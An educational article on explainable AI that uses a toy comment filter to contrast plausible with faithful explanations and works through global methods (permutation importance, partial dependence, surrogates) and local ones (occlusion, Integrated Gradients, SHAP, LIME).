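# Global, local and procedural explanations of AI model outputs, and why a plausible explanation may not be the true cause

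## Kinds of explanation, and the difference between plausible and faithful

An explanation of an AI output describes what an artificial intelligence system did with its input, or why it did so. Developers use explanations to find faults, doctors and content moderators use them to decide whether to rely on an output, and people whom a system has turned down use them to decide whether to object. The research field that produces them is called explainable AI, or XAI. Its methods produce anything from a few highlighted words to a full written justification, and with all of them a reader can find an explanation convincing even when it does not give the real cause of the output.

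A *model* is a program that turns an *input* into an *output*. Developers usually train it, adjusting a large set of internal numbers until it does well on examples, rather than writing its rules by hand. The input may be a photograph, a loan application or a comment on a website. A *feature* is one item of the input that the model uses, such as a pixel, the applicant's income or a word. The output may be a label, a text or a score, and an organisation often turns a score into a decision by setting a threshold.

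### A comment filter with a fault

Suppose a website uses a filter to keep insults out of its comments. The filter scores a comment 0.9 if it contains an insult, the word "Welsh", or both, and 0.1 otherwise. The site removes every comment that scores 0.9.

| Comment | Contains an insult | Contains "Welsh" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Welsh idiots" | yes | yes | 0.9 |
| "You idiots" | yes | no | 0.9 |
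| "Welsh choir sings tonight" | no | yes | 0.9 |
| "The choir sings tonight" | no | no | 0.1 |

Suppose a site's comment filter removes insults but also removes comments just for containing the word "Welsh", including harmless ones about choirs and rugby. When somebody posts "Welsh idiots", the filter removes the comment, and the explanation shown to the moderator highlights "idiots". The moderator has no reason to doubt this explanation, because the site forbids insults and the filter does respond to them. After reviewing a hundred insulting comments, each with the insult highlighted, the moderator will conclude that the filter works.

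The toy filter's fault is common in real classifiers. Abusive comments often mention a social group, so a model can learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of abuse. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) trained a small language model on 160,000 news-site comments. Over all comments, the model scored a toxic comment above a harmless one 94% of the time. When the harmless comment mentioned Black people and the toxic one did not, the figure fell to 76%. In its category for gay people, *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) counts 87 samples that the comment-scoring service Perspective correctly flagged as hate speech and 508 that it flagged wrongly, perhaps because people on online forums long used "gay" as a slur.

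### Global, local and procedural explanations

People who ask for an explanation of the filter may want to know different things. Those who want to know how it behaves overall need a *global explanation*, which describes a model's behaviour across all or many inputs. The rule above is a complete global explanation of the toy filter, and it exposes the fault at once. Large models have no rule that short, so a global explanation of one is always a summary that leaves things out.

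Someone who wrote a comment is more likely to ask why it scored 0.9. The answer would be a *local explanation*, which covers one output for one input, such as the highlight on "idiots". Highlights are usually based on a number for each word, which researchers compute with one of several competing formulas.

A *procedural explanation* describes how the site reached its decision, including the steps, data, rules, model version and people involved. It might state which release of the filter ran that day, who chose the threshold, and whether a moderator looked at the comment before it disappeared. A highlight contains none of this information, which is sometimes what matters most. If the site promises a human check before every removal and nobody made one, the comment's author has grounds for complaint regardless of how the words affected the filter. In *A Typology of Explanations for Explainability-by-Design*,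 Tsakalakis, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues (2024) studied loan applications and the allocation of school places, and covered the whole chain of data processing instead of the model alone. School allocation is only partly automated, so an account of the model would leave out much of the decision. They also distinguish explanations that justify an outcome (the "why") from those that show the workings (the "how"). Some laws require an organisation to provide one or both.

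Both local and global explanations can either form part of the model's own computation or come from a separate procedure afterwards. In medical image analysis, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) treats these two distinctions as independent.

A user-oriented explanation is one whose content and form somebody chose for a particular reader and task, so it may be global, local or procedural. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) ask who needs an explanation before they ask what it should cover. They sort readers into developers, operators such as doctors and bankers, validators such as auditors, and subjects, meaning the people a decision affects. They think global methods mostly suit developers and validators, and local methods mostly suit operators and subjects. That is a sensible rough guide, but the comment filter gives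 an exception. The person who wrote "Welsh choir sings tonight" is a subject, and the global rule would help that person more than any highlight, because it shows that everybody who writes "Welsh" is treated the same way. Wording varies by reader too. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) distinguishes the evidence in an explanation from its communication. A clinician may want to inspect the contribution of each feature, while a patient needs the same evidence in accessible, unalarming language.

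*Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (Yao, 2021) uses a different scheme, in which "rendering an output understandable" is a distinct type of explanation with its own standard of success. Yao's reason, which holds under either scheme, is that accuracy and understanding are separate criteria, so an explanation can meet one and fail the other.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

The usual terms for this distinction come from natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define *plausibility* as how convincing an explanation is to humans and *faithfulness* as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They criticize researchers for routinely conflating the two. Their example is a model with a second program attached that writes a sentence explaining each output. The second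 program learned from explanations written by people, so its sentences sound like human explanations, but nothing in that training ties them to what the model did.

In another of Jacovi and Goldberg's examples, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's actual reasons. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. An implausible one would at least make the judge suspicious.

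Jacovi and Goldberg reject human ratings of an explanation's quality as a test of faithfulness. Anyone who could see by inspection that an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Such ratings measure plausibility instead. Comparing a model's highlights with words that human annotators marked as relevant has the same defect, since the annotators marked what *should* matter. A model may make a mistake for reasons no annotator would think of, and an explanation of the mistake has to show those reasons.

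An explanation that helps people perform better is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, and their decisions improve, even though none of the highlights show how the model reached its answers. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls this kind of benefit *utility* and distinguishes it from both plausibility and faithfulness.

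Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation is simpler than the computation it describes, so it loses information and will be inaccurate for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and see little point in papers that refute one method after another by counterexample. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. The region matters in the comment filter example, where a method that highlights insults gives the whole cause for "You idiots" and half of it for "Welsh idiots", but has nothing to highlight in "Welsh choir sings tonight".

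The degree of faithfulness is hard to measure. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model does with related inputs. The highlight on "idiots" does badly by that standard, because an observer who relied on it would wrongly expect "Welsh choir sings tonight" to stay up. Other tests keep only the highlighted words, or delete them, and see how the model's score changes. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They attribute this to the definition of faithfulness rather than to faulty measurement. "Accurately represents the model's behaviour" leaves open which comparisons count and how to combine them, so evaluators have to justify those choices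 by how the explanation will be used.

### What it means for a word to cause a score

"True reasoning process" is an awkward phrase for a filter with two rules, and Jacovi and Goldberg themselves asked what a model's reasoning process might be. Later the same year, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) restated faithfulness as the accurate attribution of causes. In this sense, a faithful explanation states what in the input or the model caused the output. This property is also called "causal fidelity".

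The *interventionist* notion of cause, which the philosopher James Woodward worked out in detail, fits best here. One thing causes another if changing the first, and nothing else that matters, would change the second. Such a change is called an *intervention*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a barometer. Low air pressure causes both a low reading and a storm, so readings and storms go together, but setting the dial by hand doesn't change the weather. Something similar can happen with the filter. If angry people like exclamation marks, comments with exclamation marks will have high scores on average. But adding one to "The choir sings tonight" leaves the score at 0.1, so the mark is not a cause of the score.

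"Welsh idiots" is a harder case. Deleting either word leaves the score at 0.9, because the other word remains. Changing one word at a time would therefore suggest that neither causes the score, which cannot be right, since deleting both lowers it to 0.1. Geneticists meet the same problem when a backup gene takes over from a gene they have switched off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they solve it by first fixing the backup in its inactive state and then varying the other gene. The general rule is that X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y while everything else stays fixed at *some* value, which need not be the actual one. If "Welsh" is kept out of the comment, adding or deleting "idiots" moves the score between 0.1 and 0.9, and the same is true of "Welsh" if "idiots" is kept out. Both words are causes, so highlighting only one of them gives an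 incomplete explanation. *Actual Causation* (Andreas and Guenther, 2022) describes a counterfactual account that reaches the same conclusion about a neuron that fires when either of two others fires.

The rule is generous enough to count "Welsh" as a cause of the removal even though the filter would have removed the comment without it. Someone who wants to know what the filter responds to needs both words, but someone who wants to know whether the fault changed the outcome for *this* comment should be told that it did not.

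When a single word determines a model's output, replacing that word is enough to show it. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a review of a film about the history of Iran whose writer is "only disappointed that it's so short". The model labels the review negative and highlights "disappointed", but the label changes to positive when "Iran" is replaced with "Hawaii". The highlight is a plausible explanation but not a faithful one, because the country's name determined the label.

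Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, made substitutions of this kind to test four current language models. They used 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a published test suite, and changed only the group each sentence was about. This changed the verdict of one model, Hy4 Preview, on 10.5% of the hateful templates, compared with 0.9% for the most consistent model. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than otherwise identical statements about six other groups. It classed "I really can't stand women like you" as not hateful, explaining that the sentence expressed personal dislike of one individual and contained no dehumanising language or call for violence. When "trans people" replaced "women", it classed the sentence as hate speech. The second sentence contains no call for violence either, so the absence of one cannot explain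 the different verdicts. The comment filter's fault, flagging harmless mentions of a group, largely disappeared in these four models when Wang and Song kept the wording constant. Most of the apparent effect came from slurs that some groups have reclaimed.

### Convincing, faithful and right

It is easy to confuse the claims that an explanation is convincing, that it is faithful, and that the decision it explains is right. Any one of these claims can be true when the other two are false. Whether the decision is right depends on the site's policy and on the comment, so an explanation of the model cannot establish it alone.

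An explanation can be faithful without being plausible. Suppose a filter wrongly removes the comment "Welsh choir sings tonight", and the explanation highlights "Welsh", the word that caused the score. That isn't a convincing reason to remove the comment, but it is useful to a developer because it shows which word caused the mistake.

A bad explanation is not evidence that the decision was wrong. Removing "You idiots" is right under the site's policy even if the explanation highlights "You". Nobody would find that highlight convincing, and it is also unfaithful, because changing "You" to "Those" leaves the score at 0.9.

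The final example is "Welsh rugby is a joke this season", with "joke" highlighted. The word sounds hostile, and a moderator in a hurry may well accept the explanation. But grumbling about a team insults no one under the site's policy, and the filter does not count "joke" as an insult. If "triumph" replaces "joke", the score is still 0.9, because of "Welsh". The explanation is convincing, but the other two claims are false. Jacovi and Goldberg have cases like this in mind when they call the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue. The reader wants to understand how the model reached its decision, and an explanation designed to persuade hinders that most when the model is wrong.

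## Global explanations: summarising what a model does overall

Global explanations of large models vary greatly in detail. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, use the term for anything from a model's source code and training data to a plain overview such as Google's description of how its search works. They write that source code is useful in a lawsuit over an accident but may explain little in other situations. Most research methods ignore the code and use only the model's inputs and outputs. An analyst runs the model on many cases and condenses the results into a ranking, a curve or a short list of rules.

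### Permutation importance

Permutation importance ranks features by how much the model's accuracy depends on them. The analyst measures the model's error on cases with known answers, then shuffles one feature's values among the cases, leaving the other features unchanged, and measures the error again. The rise in error is that feature's importance. Repeating this for every feature gives the ranking.

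Suppose that 10% of a site's comments contain an insult and a further 1% contain only "Welsh", with too few containing both to matter. The site's policy is to remove only insults, so the filter has an initial error rate of 1%. Shuffling the "insult" feature raises the error rate to 18.9%, because the filter now misses most insulting comments and treats a tenth of the clean ones as insulting. Shuffling the "Welsh" feature lowers the error rate slightly, to 0.9%, because it sometimes moves the feature to an insulting comment, which the filter is right to remove anyway.

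By this measure "Welsh" has no importance, although it causes all of the filter's mistakes. Permutation importance measures how much a feature contributes to correct answers, and "Welsh" contributes only errors. If an analyst instead compared the filter's decisions before and after shuffling, they would find that shuffling "Welsh" changes 1.9% of decisions and shuffling "insult" changes 17.9%.

The ranking also describes only one model. According to the ICO's *Annexe 3*, a guide to explanation methods from the UK's data protection regulator, several models may fit the same data equally well but rely on very different features. A feature's high score is therefore no evidence that it matters in the real world, or that the next version of the model will use it.

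### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

A ranking leaves out the direction of an effect. A *partial dependence plot* supplies it by drawing the model's average output against the value of one feature. To see how a house-price model uses floor area, an analyst sets the floor area of every house in the data to 50 square metres, leaves the other features alone, and averages the model's predictions. Doing the same at 60, 70 and so on gives the points of a curve. In symbols, the height of the curve at value v is

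PD(v) = (1/n) × [f(v, r₁) + f(v, r₂) + … + f(v, rₙ)]

where f is the model, n is the number of cases, and r₁ to rₙ are the remaining features of each case.

Averaging can hide an effect completely. For example, a model might have two features: x, which lies between 0 and 1, and z, which is 1 in half the cases and 0 in the rest. The output is x when z is 1, and 1 − x when z is 0.

| Value of x | Output when z = 1 | Output when z = 0 | Average (partial dependence) |
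|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

At every value v the average is ½v + ½(1 − v) = ½, so the curve is flat at 0.5. The output depends on x in every case, rising with x in one half of the data and falling in the other, but someone reading the plot would conclude that the model ignores x. The ICO suggests adding an *individual conditional expectation* plot, which draws one line per case instead of averaging them. Here it would show two sets of lines crossing in an X. Permutation importance would also detect the effect, since shuffling x changes the output by ⅓ on average if the values of x are evenly spread, but it would not show that the effect has opposite directions in the two halves.

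Partial dependence has a second weakness when features are correlated. Setting every floor area to 50 square metres produces some houses of that size with eight bedrooms. The training data probably contained no such houses, but the model's predictions for them count fully towards the average. *Accumulated local effects* plots avoid most of this problem. The analyst divides the range of floor areas into intervals, takes only the houses within each interval, and changes their floor area from the interval's lower edge to its upper edge. The average change in the prediction is the local effect, and adding up these effects from left to right gives the curve. A house of 52 square metres moves only between, say, 50 and 60, where its other features are still believable. The ICO warns that very narrow intervals give unstable estimates, while very wide ones smooth over real detail. In the x and z example,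 this curve is also flat, because within each interval half the outputs rise and half fall by the same amount.

### Surrogate models

A surrogate replaces the whole model with one short enough to read. The analyst runs the opaque model on many inputs, records its outputs, and trains a small decision tree or list of if-then rules to reproduce them, including the wrong ones. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, call this "model induction", because it needs only the model's input-output behaviour. Analysts usually judge a surrogate by how often its outputs agree with the model's.

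For the comment filter, with the same mix of comments as before, a natural surrogate is the rule "remove insults".

| Comment contains | Share of comments | Filter | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insult | 10% | removes | removes |
| Only "Welsh" | 1% | removes | keeps |
| Neither | 89% | keeps | keeps |

The surrogate agrees with the filter on 99% of comments, but it is wrong about every comment that contains only "Welsh". On a site with 100,000 comments, that leaves 1,000 removals that the surrogate doesn't explain, and those are the removals that somebody should complain about.

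This omission follows from the way such rules are learned. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, gives a standard objective for learning short rule lists. The program minimises the share of cases the list gets wrong plus a penalty, λ, for each rule. A rule about "Welsh" would reduce the surrogate's errors by 0.01. If λ is 0.02, the penalty is larger than that reduction and the program leaves the rule out. If λ is 0.005, the program includes it. Whether the explanation shows the filter's fault therefore depends on a setting that the analyst may have chosen to keep the list short.

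A surrogate can also match a model's outputs while relying on different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a surrogate can use race to imitate a model that never receives it. COMPAS may depend on race only through those correlations. She would prefer to call such approximations "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

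### Averages of local scores

SHAP and LIME, two methods that score each feature's contribution to a single output, can also produce a global ranking of features if the analyst averages the scores over many cases. Analysts usually drop the plus and minus signs before averaging, because otherwise a feature that raises half the outputs and lowers the rest could average to zero, like x above.

Checking such a ranking requires a model whose true ranking is known. One candidate is the *explainable boosting machine* (EBM), which learns a curve for each feature, usually with a few extra terms for pairs of features, and adds up the values. Because the prediction is this sum, *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the EBM's explanations of individual predictions as exact.

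Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained an EBM on a US health survey to detect which respondents had had a heart attack. They then applied SHAP and LIME to it as if it were opaque, although anyone can look up the curves that make up the model. They measured agreement with the true feature ranking by Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. A general-purpose version of SHAP reached 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. LIME did poorly, staying near 0.63 however many samples it had, and the overlap score they report implies that its top ten features included only about six of the true top ten.

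### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin concludes that people should not use opaque models with explanations attached to make important decisions. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would make the original model unnecessary, and any other explanation is wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a judge looking at one defendant cannot tell whether it is wrong in that case. For bail, parole or medical treatment, Rudin would use a model that people can read directly, so that the explanation is the computation itself.

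Rudin's main example is a list of three rules that a program learned from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. On the Broward data its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If 1% of the entries on COMPAS forms are mistyped, more than half of the forms will contain a mistake. She thinks the three rules have not replaced COMPAS largely because no company could make money from them.

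COMPAS is an unusual black box, as Rudin acknowledges. Experts designed it by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the owner published it. It is opaque because it is a trade secret, so a court or legislature could change that without any advance in machine learning.

### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models necessarily predict less well, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages, incomes and test results. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Much larger gains came from reading the models to find and correct faults in the data.

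The heart-attack study supports her. Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared ten kinds of model on 442,067 respondents. The EBM scored a person who had had a heart attack above one who had not 84.3% of the time, and the best of the others, a large pretrained model called TabICL, did so 84.4% of the time. The EBM took a tenth of a second to score a test set of 88,413 people, while TabICL took 19 minutes. Earlier studies had included two features that may come after the heart attack: whether a respondent had a diagnosis of angina or coronary disease, and whether they had had a chest scan. Removing these features lowered every model's result by about five percentage points, roughly eleven times the difference between the best and worst of the ten.

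The EBM compares less favourably across many datasets. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built a public ranking of models for tabular data from 51 datasets that they selected by hand out of 1,053. In the version of the ranking that *TabAbax* (2026) reprints, with 99 entries, the EBM has a rating of 1,254 and the leading model 1,957. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a lead of 400 points corresponds to winning ten times out of eleven (Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2026, *Lost in Aggregation*). The leading model's 703-point lead over the EBM corresponds to winning on about 98% of datasets.

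Elo counts wins but ignores their size, so a model that always loses narrowly gets a very low rating. TabArena therefore also reports *improvability*, the percentage by which the best model's error on a dataset is lower than the given model's. The EBM's average is 20.6%, against 4.4% for the leader. In the heart-attack study, the same calculation gives the EBM less than 1%. The readable model performed almost as well as the best one in that study, but this is not typical of TabArena. Simpler readable models do even worse. In a smaller TabArena comparison in *Thinking in Depth* (2026), the best linear model came 33rd out of 37.

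Other recent work gives Rudin more support. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the family of additive models that includes the EBM, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes those results as strong evidence against a general trade-off. Billa and colleagues also compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, but did not include opaque models. EBMs and fitted formulas did best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no predictions, no method was reliably ahead, and a dataset's characteristics gave little guidance on which to choose. Methods that search for very short models took much longer to train, a drawback Rudin had conceded.

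Rudin could fairly object that TabArena compares models on fixed data. Erickson and colleagues did no feature engineering, so nobody rebuilt the features after seeing how the models used them, and they say that doing so might change the ranking. Rudin's grid project gained most from that work. Still, an analyst can read an EBM, repair the data and then train the opaque model on the repaired version, so her objection supports having a readable model but doesn't establish that it should make the final predictions.

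On this evidence, there is a trade-off between accuracy and readability on average, but it is negligible for some problems. An organisation can find out whether its problem is one of these only by trying both kinds of model. Under one of Rudin's policy proposals, anyone introducing an opaque model would have to report how accurate the readable alternatives were. Her stronger proposal would forbid the opaque model wherever a readable one does equally well.

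### Readable rules on unreadable features

Simple rules can also fail to explain a model when their inputs are hard to interpret. Suppose the site replaces its filter with a single rule that removes any comment with an insult score above 0.5. The rule is easy to read, but it explains almost nothing if a neural network computes the score, and the network may well have learned to raise the score for the word "Welsh". Ordinary data preparation can cause a milder version of this problem. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) points out that preprocessing may change the meaning or unit of an input, so that a simple formula no longer refers to anything the reader recognises.

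*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes KernelICL, a system that predicts by taking a weighted average of the known answers for earlier cases. Users can inspect the weights. On 55 datasets, KernelICL was 82.88% accurate, within 0.2% of TabICL, the opaque model on which it builds. A doctor could see which past patients most influenced a prediction. But the weights depend on how close the patients' *embeddings* are. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for each patient, and the doctor cannot see what made two patients' embeddings close.

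Rudin's claim about accuracy assumes that the features have a natural meaning. Those in loan and bail records mostly do, but pixels do not, and single words do only partly, since their effect depends on the words around them. Rudin argues that designers can build some forms of readability into image models without losing accuracy, though she admits that readability is much harder to define for images.

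### What an auditor can learn

Global explanations suit auditors, who ask how a system treats large numbers of people. A curve can show that a model's predicted risk falls at an age where doctors would expect it to rise. Auditors can also compare error rates between groups without looking inside the model. Bin Tareaf and colleagues set a threshold meant to catch at least 85% of past heart attacks, but their EBM caught 89.0% of men's and only 75.4% of women's. An opaque model had almost the same gap, so the gap came from the data and the threshold, and choosing a readable model had not prevented it.

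The same kind of breakdown would expose the comment filter's fault, provided that the auditor thought of checking comments that contain "Welsh".

Summaries are weaker evidence of whether a model uses a forbidden feature, such as race or sex where the law bars their use. A surrogate may use race even though the model never receives it, as may have happened with COMPAS. A summary can also miss a feature the model does use, as when permutation importance gave "Welsh" a score of about zero. If the model is readable, reading it shows whether it uses the feature. Otherwise, intervening on the feature gives better evidence than a summary.

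Even when an audit finds that a model doesn't use a feature such as sex, the model's outputs can still differ between groups. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues deleted every term involving sex from their EBM, the gap between men and women, which averaged 12.8 percentage points over repeated runs, fell only to 4.3. They attribute the remainder to proxies, other features that carry information about sex. To reduce the gap to about one point, they had to adjust the model separately for men and women, which meant using the feature they had deleted.

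### From the average to one person

Ten out of every eleven comments that the filter removes contain an insult. This fact is useful to the site's operator, but it gives the person who posted "Welsh choir sings tonight" a false reason for the removal. An average may not resemble any of the cases behind it. In the example with x and z, the average output at x = 0.9 is 0.5, but every actual case with that x gets either 0.9 or 0.1. Which output a case gets depends on z, which the partial dependence curve averages out.

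People can apply a complete rule to their own case, which they can't reliably do with a summary. A 19-year-old man with no previous offences can read Rudin's list and see that the first line covers him because of his age and sex. An accurate summary of the same list might be that previous offences account for most of its predictions of arrest. If his lawyer relied on that summary, she would prepare to argue about previous offences, when the prediction for him was based on his age and sex.

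## Local explanations: how words and features are scored and highlighted

Most local explanations start as a list of scores, one for each feature of the input. A feature attribution method computes these scores from a model, one input and the model's output for that input. A positive score means that the feature raised the output, and a negative score means that it lowered it. A program then turns the scores into a highlight. For "Welsh idiots", for which the comment filter outputs 0.9, there are only two words to score, but the standard methods give them different scores because they define a contribution differently.

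In the formulas below, f(x) is the model's output for the input x, and i is one feature of that input.

### Occlusion

The simplest method deletes one word, runs the model again and records how far the output falls:

occlusion(i) = f(x) − f(x without i)

Occlusion measures how much a model's output changes when one word or image region is hidden and everything else stays in place. An early version, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), moved a grey square across a photograph and tracked the classifier's output, to check whether the classifier had located the object or was relying on its surroundings. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased single words from film reviews and measured the effect on the model's probability for the correct label. Some words had negative scores because the model did better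 without them. One was "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", which is praise. They used such cases to identify kinds of sentence that misled the model, including irony and phrases like "i should be enjoying this".

Deleting either word of "Welsh idiots" alone leaves the score at 0.9, so occlusion gives each word an importance of 0. Li and colleagues' second technique handles this case by looking for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the model's decision, which here is both words. A 30-word comment has more than a billion possible sets, so they trained a program by trial and reward to pick words instead of testing every set.

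Deletion can also leave text that nobody would write, and the model may react to the oddness rather than to the missing word. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid this by treating the word as unknown. They average over everything that could stand in its place, weighting each candidate by how probable the model finds it there. Their score is

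A(i) = log [ P(response | full prompt) ÷ P(response | prompt with word i unknown) ]

This wouldn't help with "Welsh idiots". The word "Welsh" is still there whatever replaces "idiots", so the two probabilities are equal and the logarithm of their ratio is 0.

### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

The gradient method uses the slope of the output with respect to each feature:

gradient(i) = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

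The slope, or gradient, is how fast the output would change if the feature changed very slightly. A neural network can compute all the slopes in one backward pass, whereas occlusion needs a separate run for every feature. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used gradients to draw a *saliency map*, which marks the areas of an image that matter most for a given class. Because a word cannot change slightly, the slopes in a language model are computed for the numbers in the word's embedding. Analysts often multiply each slope by the corresponding number and add up the results to score the word.

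People who score words with gradients also have to choose which output to differentiate. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) computes separate scores for one candidate next word, the whole distribution of next words, and the model's uncertainty. The same prompt can therefore have several correct highlights, depending on which output is chosen.

Gradients miss a feature's contribution where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that equals x up to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the gradient method gives x no credit, even though raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

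Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects slopes along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the actual input:

IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ] dα

α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The result is the part of the output's change due to feature i when all the features move together from baseline to input. In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying that by 2 gives x a score of 1, the full change in the output. For real networks, Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points along the path were usually enough. They recommend checking that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called *completeness*.

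The toy filter accepts only whole words, so it has no slopes until someone defines its output for values between a word being absent (0) and present (1). One formula that matches the filter in all four cases is 0.1 + 0.8(a + b − ab), where a stands for the insult and b for "Welsh". At a = b = 1 both slopes are 0, the same scores that occlusion gives. Integrated Gradients, starting from a = b = 0, gives each word 0.4.

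The 2017 paper also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its type with certain desirable properties. Other researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) replaced the claim with four sets of conditions, each of which only Integrated Gradients satisfies within a class of methods.

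### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Applied to a comment, the method starts with no words, adds them one at a time, and records how much the output changes as each word arrives. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the changes. In symbols,

φ(i) = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

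where n is the number of words, S runs over every set of words that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of words in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before i. A Shapley value is thus a word's average effect over all the orders in which the comment could have been assembled.

"Welsh idiots" has only two orders.

| Order | Change from "idiots" | Change from "Welsh" |
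|---|---|---|
| "idiots" first | 0.8 | 0 |
| "Welsh" first | 0 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The scores add up to 0.8, which is the filter's output for the comment (0.9) minus its output for an empty comment (0.1). Both words get equal credit, so this explanation shows the fault that occlusion missed.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applies Shapley values to models in general. It belongs to a family of methods that explain an output as a starting value plus one score per feature. Lundberg and Lee proved that, within this family, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the starting value and the scores add up to the output, a missing feature gets a score of 0, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination of features.

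Even 20 words have more than a million subsets, so SHAP software usually works from a sample of them. It also has to fill in values for the missing features. Lundberg and Lee define the ideal values as those one would expect given the known features, but a common shortcut draws them as if the features were unrelated. For a house-price model, that can again produce the eight-bedroom house of 50 square metres. The ICO warns that this shortcut makes SHAP less reliable when features interact.

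Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree about the filter but can differ in other cases. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline to the inputs. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the numbers can be changed from 0 to their actual values. In either order, the output rises only when the second change is made, so each number gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

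### LIME

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a small surrogate model around a single input. It makes many variants of a comment by deleting random words, runs the original model on each, and looks for the simple additive formula that best imitates the results on variants close to the original. The formula has the form

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ

where zᵢ is 1 if the variant z keeps word i and 0 if it does not. LIME chooses the weights w to minimise

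Σ over z of π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

The factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) makes a variant count less as its distance D from the original comment grows. The analyst sets the width σ. The weights w₁ to wₙ become the words' scores.

"Welsh idiots" has four variants, including the original and the empty comment. If all four count equally, the best fit has slopes of 0.4 for both words and an intercept w₀ of 0.3. It predicts 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.1 for the original comment, which scored 0.9.

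| Comment | Filter | LIME, equal weighting | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Welsh idiots" | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| "idiots" | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| "Welsh" | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| (empty) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

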